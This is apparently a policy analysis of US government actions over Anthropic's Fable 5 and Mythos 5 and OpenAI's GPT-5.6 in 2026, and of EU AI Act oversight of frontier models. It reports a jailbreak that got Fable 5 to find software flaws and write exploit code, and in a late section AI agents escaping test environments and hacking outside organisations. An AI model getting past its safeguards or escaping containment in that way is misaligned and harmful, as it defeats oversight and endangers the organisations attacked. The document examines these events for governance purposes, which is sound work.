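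## When the US government stopped and cleared models in June and July 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for voluntary review, the US government used a legal power to force Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already in use. The public had been using one of them for three days. Two weeks later, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the government asked the company to hold the model back but did not order it to.

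### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had approved the deployment, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports only that the authorities raised no objections when Anthropic announced its plans. Neither report cites a document that records an approval.

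Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly told senior officials that his researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Officials then had tense calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard about a security threat before then.

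At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. Anthropic disabled both models for all users that night.

The bypass was a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full cyber abilities.

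Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. It reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. This is more specific than anything the government has published, and outsiders who had Amazon's report could check it. But it covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, and a more determined attacker might have got more.

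### The government's reasons

Officials gave several explanations for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said another company's jailbreak had prompted the decision. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

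Officials also blamed the company's attitude. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" in its response. Several sources said the government had told the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained only a demand to take the model down, with no details.

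These reasons imply different conditions for returning the models to the market. Anthropic could improve its safeguards against the bypass, but only the government could harden government systems, and neither step would necessarily restore trust. A company could not tell from the letter what would be enough.

An earlier dispute with Anthropic made the government's motive harder to judge. In early March, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it sought to exclude mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons from its contracts. Anthropic is fighting that designation in court. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The government's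 treatment of OpenAI two weeks later gives his denial some support, since it suggests that officials were worried about a level of capability and not just about one company.

### How an export rule shut down a model worldwide

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to inform a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS normally controls exports through published rules. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

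The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

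Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco reads controlled source code, the law treats the code as exported to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Lutnick applied the same idea to using an AI model, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad.

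The order restricted access to both models only for foreigners. But it took effect at once, Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, so Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. A company that already checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, however dangerous the government thought the model was.

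### Legal doubts about the order

Lawyers have mostly questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, according to Mayer Brown. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend controls to remote access and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

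Commerce could reply that access lets outsiders copy a model through distillation, in which they train another model on its answers. This is the best argument for treating use as a release of technology, and Anthropic itself has warned about distillation by Chinese companies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by likening this laborious copying to reconstructing source code from the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version they work from.

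Rozenshtein sees another possible legal basis for the ban. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer could contain such information if it helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. On this view, the dangerous answers are the exports. Commerce could then justify banning all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop those answers, which was in dispute. He calls the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

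A separate problem is the order's scope, which Just Security calls unprecedented because it covered every foreign national rather than particular buyers. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for barring civilians in other countries. Even so, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence.

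On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and who would decide when access could return.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for ordinary export licences. Kessler said BIS had acted on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

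That answer seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI formed that opinion after 12 June, or if Lutnick gave more weight to Amazon's findings. Without the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the department's own testers supported the order.

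Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. The case therefore produced no ruling that could have helped the next company judge whether it would have to obey such a letter.

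### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that he had determined "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex listed the permitted organisations, and the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

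Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted, so Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense because the government knew who would use Mythos.

Although Anthropic considered the technique in Amazon's report a minor risk, it meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

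The company also promised to give government partners expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign its own technical staff to work with the government's evaluators and provide computing power for testing.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security problems proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 had returned for some US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners in the US and abroad.

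### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before it launched the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that each customer would need government approval or that it could start with only about 20 customers.

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

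In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges, however, that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and gives that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI and the government disagreed more about who should control the rollout than about whether to do it in phases.

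The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI continued testing, and CAISI ran its own tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but he did not say what the changes were (Smillie, 2026). Users therefore can't tell whether the government's involvement made the model safer.

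### Did the government have to approve GPT-5.6?

In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that during the preview the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Lutnick had called him after OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, and warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. The Decoder reported both details, citing The Information. A source described the call to Axios in milder terms, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

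OpenAI's public wording was more careful. It wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean it informed the government as a courtesy. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers first needed government clearance, and that OpenAI explained it shared names and the government gave feedback.

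On 7 July a source said that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the wider launch. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes a White House official who rejected the term: "No such permission is required or granted." The official also said that any tests or meetings were voluntary. According to Smillie, OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leadership.

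The White House official's account is more accurate about the law. As Cybersecurity Dive pointed out, OpenAI was following a request, not a legally binding order. Nobody has identified a statute that required it to wait. The other reports describe what happened more accurately. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the restriction, but still kept its flagship product from most of its customers for almost two weeks.

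OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models. Kessler later told the House hearing that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the route in the June executive order, and that companies now knew this, according to S&P Global. In June, an administration official had also said that any future model above Mythos's level would need to go through the government before release. Both remarks are hard to reconcile with the review being voluntary.

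### Approval without a published standard

When Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Eight days later the White House official denied that the government granted any such permission. The official was talking about OpenAI, but there is no published rule under which one company's model would need approval and the other's would not.

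The government also hadn't published a standard that Fable 5 failed on 12 June and met on 30 June. The new classifier presumably made the difference, but the department didn't say how much protection it required. If blocking 99% of attempts was enough, the next developer would want to know whether blocking 95% would be too, and whether that depends on what the other 5% could achieve.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking for its standards, its legal authority and the names of the responsible agencies and officials (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and whether a company could submit technical evidence or appeal. They also asked how the government would record model changes that it had requested informally. The unpublished framework that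 agencies completed that month might answer some of these questions.

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard that the order implied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. It said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. It has begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find.

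Such a scale would help officials compare bypasses. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same things. But someone would still have to decide how high a score justifies a recall, and companies that draft the scale have an interest in setting that threshold high.

OpenAI wrote that government control of access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. After the model was released, Altman was more positive and said that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

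The senators also argued that companies may choose a Chinese model if they can't predict when the government will cut off an American one. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence, since many things move a share price. The concern about unpredictable cutoffs is stronger, because a hospital or bank that builds its systems around a model needs to know that the model will still be available next week.

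### The five questions applied to both cases

The answers differ between Fable 5's first release and its return, because the licence requirement existed only in between.

| Question | Fable 5, first release on 9 June | Fable 5, return on 1 July | GPT-5.6, wide release on 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Doubtful: export controls might have applied, but nobody had used them in this way | Partly: the licence requirement covered foreign users, and no court tested it | Doubtful: officials made a request, with the same untested power behind it |
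| Statement | Partly: the government tested the safeguards | Partly: officials had Amazon's findings and tests of the new safeguards | Partly: officials saw the model and CAISI tested it |
| Decision | No: nobody had to approve the release | Yes, for foreign users: the restriction stayed until Lutnick lifted it | No in law, though OpenAI waited for a green light |
| Answerability | No | Partly: Lutnick signed, but his reasons remain largely private | No: no named official took responsibility for the release |
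| Voice | No | No | No |

No entry for Statement is a clear yes. Officials had a lot of information about each model, but it mostly concerned cyber capability, and no public source shows that either company gave them a written account of all the remaining risk. The biological risks of Fable 5, for instance, played no visible part in the order or its withdrawal.

The suspension also shows that people can need a say when an official refuses a risk, as well as when one accepts it. British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to the British MP Al Carns, and lost it overnight because of a foreign government's decision. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, but nobody was required to consult them.

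### Whether lifting the controls accepted the risk

Lutnick came closer to accepting the risk of a frontier model than any other official in these two cases. He could refuse a licence while the requirement was in force. In a letter of 26 June quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government "to address risks associated with the Covered Models", meaning the two models. He then made a determination in his own name about one model and a list of users. A military risk acceptance has the same basic form, since it applies to a particular system in particular conditions.

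Lutnick made a narrower determination. Export control law concerns who may obtain a technology, and he based both of his June decisions on "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them. The licence requirement was never meant to prevent a US citizen from using Fable 5 to attack a hospital in Ohio, or to prevent an accident in which the model itself did damage. Lutnick had no duty to consider these risks, so his signature can't reasonably count as accepting them.

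The withdrawal of 30 June let far more people use a model than the letter of 26 June did, but it is weaker evidence of risk acceptance. An official who removes a licence requirement may judge the remaining risk tolerable, or may only think that export control is no longer the right way to deal with it. Lutnick's public use of the word "approve" supports the first reading, but no known document identifies the remaining risk, sets a limit for it or makes him responsible if the judgement proves wrong.

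Lutnick can fairly be said to have accepted the risk of diversion that came with giving the organisations on his list access to Mythos 5. He also approved Fable 5's return to foreign markets. Anthropic alone accepted the rest of the risk. Given the White House's denial, no official can be named as responsible for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI must answer for the whole release.

### Whether earlier testing protected the companies

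Testing before launch gave Anthropic no legal protection. If the government informally approved Fable 5, the approval lasted three days. The think tank CEPA objected that within 24 hours of a company's complaint, officials had disabled a model they had themselves reviewed and cleared.

Changing a decision after new evidence can be reasonable. The US military does it too, but its officials work from a recorded rating, and the Air Force's interim acceptance can keep equipment in service in the meantime. Anthropic had no recorded approval, and a source close to the company says it had 90 minutes.

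Testing may still have helped the company negotiate. CAISI already knew the model and could compare the new safeguards with the old ones, which probably made it easier to reach an agreement within 18 days. OpenAI's month of previews didn't prevent restrictions either, though the company avoided a formal order and a recall.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode might discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government about their models. Amazon's report went to officials, and a competitor or customer with a similar finding now knows how much damage such a report can do. But a developer that hides a weakness risks a worse reaction when someone else finds it. Anthropic chose to share more after the suspension, and Altman expected OpenAI's next release to go more smoothly because the company now understood the process.

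## What the EU AI Act requires before and after a model reaches the market

US officials had no published standard when they cleared frontier models in June and July 2026. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets out developers' duties in law and has a regulator to enforce them, but it lets a company put a frontier model on the European market without anyone's permission. The company assesses the risk and decides whether to accept it, and the European Commission supervises. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, press for its recall and fine the company.

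### Which models face the strictest duties

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The strictest duties apply to GPAI models with systemic risk. This risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful models, and it can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 55*, in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, reproduces this definition.

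A model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official copy of the current text, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

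Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a well-designed smaller model may be more capable than a larger one. However, a company can calculate the figure before training begins. The Act calls the company that develops a model and places it on the market the "provider". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company that commits to a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore arguably has to notify the Commission before the model exists.

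This notification is not an application for permission. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument, but their disagreement is about which duties apply. The Commission must also publish a list of GPAI models with systemic risk. Providers of listed models have extra duties, but a listing is not an approval.

The duties depend on where a company supplies the model, not where it has its offices. A company places a model on the market when, as part of its business, it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use, whether or not customers pay. The duties do not apply to a launch limited to the United States. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

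### What Article 55 demands

Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk have four duties under Article 55, on top of the documentation and copyright rules that apply to GPAI models generally. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, left these four duties as they were. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests;
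- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Article 55 sets no limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation and doesn't require the provider to show anyone its assessment before launch. *Article 53* requires the provider to keep technical documentation, including test results, but to give it to the AI Office only on request.

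Before launching a model in the EU, a provider based elsewhere must appoint an authorised representative there to check that it has written the documentation and met its obligations. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why, which could give the regulator an early warning. But the provider chooses its own representative and can presumably find another if one resigns. The representative's job is also to check compliance, and a compliant provider can still run a risk that many people would reject.

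### The acceptance decision in the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how a provider should assess systemic risk or when it should stop. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted in a process run by the AI Office, fills much of this gap. The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 lets providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to GPAI models with systemic risk, and a company that signs it commits to the following steps, in order.

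1. The company writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk, including the criteria by which it will judge a risk acceptable.
2. It identifies the risks its model may pose. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.
3. It analyses each risk through testing and other evidence. It normally brings in independent evaluators as well, although the Code allows exceptions.
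4. It compares the results with its criteria, leaving a safety margin for error, and determines whether the risks are acceptable.
5. It decides whether to proceed. If the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or take other suitable measures, and then assess the risks again before going ahead.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report.

The signatory carries out every step itself. It specifies the criteria, makes the determination and decides whether to go ahead. The Code gives the AI Office no part in the fifth step, and the sixth requires the signatory to report a decision it has already made. OpenAI's framework likewise assigns the fourth step to OpenAI.

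The Model Report is the best statement of residual risk that any public body routinely receives about a frontier model. In it, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin and identify conditions in which the justification would fail. It must also explain how it decided to proceed, including any outside input. This document would be more useful than any system card to someone trying to find out who accepted the risk of a release. The public usually can't get it, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

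The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first, so the AI Office may receive the full justification three weeks after people have begun using the model. Even a report that arrives on launch day leaves no time for anyone to read it and object before the release.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among those that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on transparency, but that code concerns matters such as labelling AI-generated images, so signing it does not show how a company decides what systemic risk to accept.

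A company that refuses to sign the Safety and Security chapter still has all the duties in Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", but the Act doesn't require the company to wait for the result of that assessment before it launches a model. Signing has a practical benefit because the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

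### What the Commission can do

The Commission alone enforces the rules for GPAI models, and it gives the work to its AI Office. It can begin by asking for documents. When it does, it must state the legal basis for the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer.

If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. CAISI and UK AISI get much less access, and companies give it voluntarily.

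Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can then ask the provider to take measures to comply with certain duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". To ask for mitigation, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but it doesn't need to show that the provider broke a rule. It can therefore judge the risk directly, as a military official does.

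A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules on GPAI models, giving misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation.

The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if the case is urgent and involves a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include preventing a model "from being made available on the market". The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

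This is the closest thing in EU law to a power to forbid a frontier release, but it may be hard to use in time because the Commission must find that, at first sight, the provider has infringed the AI Act. Most evidence of this would be inside the company until launch, and the Act largely excludes research and testing before then. A provider could also challenge the power itself. The Commission created it in a regulation based on two articles of the Act, one about arranging evaluations and the other about procedure in cases that may lead to a fine. The Act's article on recalls mentions only requests. The power would be more secure if a court upheld it or legislators wrote it into the Act.

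### A release by an imagined provider

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, is based in California, has signed the Code and had a worldwide turnover of €2 billion in 2026. Its new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and its filter misses 50 requests for such help a month. The dates below are invented, except where the last column gives a legal limit.

| Date | Event | Legal limit on timing |
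|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Larkfield commits itself to a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations | None |
| 15 February | Larkfield notifies the Commission | Two weeks after it knows the model will qualify |
| 10 May | Larkfield's chief executive finds the risk acceptable, and the company sends its Model Report and launches in the EU | Under the Code, the report is due by launch |
| 1 June | The Commission asks for the filter's test results, and Larkfield leaves out the worst ones | The Commission sets the deadline for a reply |
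| 6 July | The Commission demands access to the model | The Commission sets the deadline for access |
| 1 September | After an evaluation, the Commission asks Larkfield to restrict the model until the filter improves, and Larkfield refuses | None |
| 4 October | The Commission sends Larkfield its preliminary findings | None |
| 25 October | Larkfield replies | It must have at least 21 days |
| 10 December | The Commission fines Larkfield | None in this example |

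The fine can be as high as €60 million, which is 3% of Larkfield's €2 billion turnover. If its turnover had been €300 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of turnover (€9 million). Larkfield can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission moves fairly quickly in this example, but by the time it asks for restrictions on 1 September, Europeans have been exposed to the model for 114 days and the filter has missed nearly 190 dangerous requests.

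The size of the fine also affects whether a company complies. A company earning €500 million a year from a model might pay a €60 million fine rather than withdraw it, although it would risk further penalties and an interim order. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, which few boards would ignore.

### Why high-risk systems get an outside check and models don't

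The AI Act treats some other products more strictly before sale. High-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices and biometric identification tools, must go through a conformity assessment to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Many providers may do this assessment themselves, but for some systems an independent organisation called a notified body must do it, and the provider can't lawfully sell the product without its certificate.

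Under Article 9, the provider must bring the system's residual risk to an acceptable level, and it is the first to judge whether it has done so. The notified body then checks the system and its paperwork against the law. Even a notified body, then, isn't quite an external acceptor of risk. But it must reach a decision, and it can refuse a certificate before anyone is exposed. No outsider has both that duty and that power over a frontier model.

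The Act defines conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems, probably in part because assessors under European product law test a product against its intended purpose. For example, they check that a system for reading X-rays does so safely. A GPAI model has no single purpose, and its provider can't list everything that customers will do with it. Legislators therefore applied the outside check to finished products in certain sensitive fields and gave model providers broader duties to manage risk.

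An assessor also needs a standard to test against, and the European standard that Article 55 refers to doesn't exist yet. Even for high-risk systems with a narrow purpose, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing standards and in setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in listed fields such as biometrics until 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

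These are good reasons not to demand a certificate that a GPAI model is safe for every use, but weaker reasons for having no outside decision at all. An authority could examine a few specific dangers, such as help with making pathogens, without predicting every use of the model. It is also odd that software for helping doctors read scans may need an outside body's certificate when a far more capable model with dangerous knowledge of biology does not.

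The Act also requires prior approval for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale. The provider must send a testing plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow approval by silence, where the provider must wait for an authorisation. Approval by silence would fail the Decision question in this test for an external acceptor. But the provider still has to ask and wait, which it never has to do before releasing a GPAI model.

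### The first inquiries, into OpenAI and Anthropic

Enforcement began with incidents during testing rather than with a release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was looking into both companies.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the website Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. The Commission also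 wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisation based in the EU.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg attributed the plans to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the Commission could still decide not to go ahead.

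Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect. They could examine a few models closely, particularly with help from outside experts, but reviewing every release by every provider before launch would be a much bigger job.

### The dispute over the research exemption

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Both happened during tests, and Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a GPAI model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before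 placing them on the market.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg answered this argument by saying that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act didn't cover anything that happened before launch. One way to reconcile the two articles is to read the Act as requiring a provider with a model on the market to have assessed the dangers of developing it, even though the Act didn't regulate that work as it happened.

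The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that hacks a real company has certainly affected the real world, but the companies can reply that they planned tests in closed environments and that an escape doesn't turn a simulation into a field trial. That is probably the more natural reading, but it has the awkward result that a company that contained its tests badly would avoid a rule that applies to a company that openly tests its model in the real world.

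The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it is much harder to apply to tests of a model that is already on sale. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explained that a provider may do this by building the model into its own AI system and putting that system into service. There is an exception for some purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

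OpenAI may have a further defence based on timing. It disclosed its incident in July, and the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The duties in Article 55 had applied for almost a year by then, so the Commission could argue that OpenAI had broken an existing rule. OpenAI could respond that the Commission shouldn't penalise conduct from before it had the power to impose fines.

On the wording of the AI Act alone, the companies have the better case if the models had never been released and the tests were supposed to be isolated. The Commission's case is stronger if the model was already on the European market, or if the company's replies show that it never properly considered the risk of an escape. If the companies' reading prevails, developers alone will decide under the Act whether to run a dangerous test, and the Commission won't be able to penalise that decision afterwards.

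### Does the Commission accept a risk by doing nothing?

The Commission is arguably a reluctant acceptor. It receives a Model Report from each signatory at about the time of launch. It can demand almost unlimited access to the model, ask for a recall and fine a company that refuses. If officials read a report, understand that a filter misses one dangerous request in 200 and take no action, they have in a sense decided that this risk to the public is acceptable. An EU resident who later suffers harm could reasonably ask why officials allowed the model to remain on sale.

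The argument is weaker legally, because the Act provides that the Commission "may" use these powers and sets no deadline for officials to read a Model Report or reach a conclusion about it. Their silence could mean that they found the risk tolerable, that they were still investigating, or that nobody had opened the report, which is a realistic possibility with 36 evaluators.

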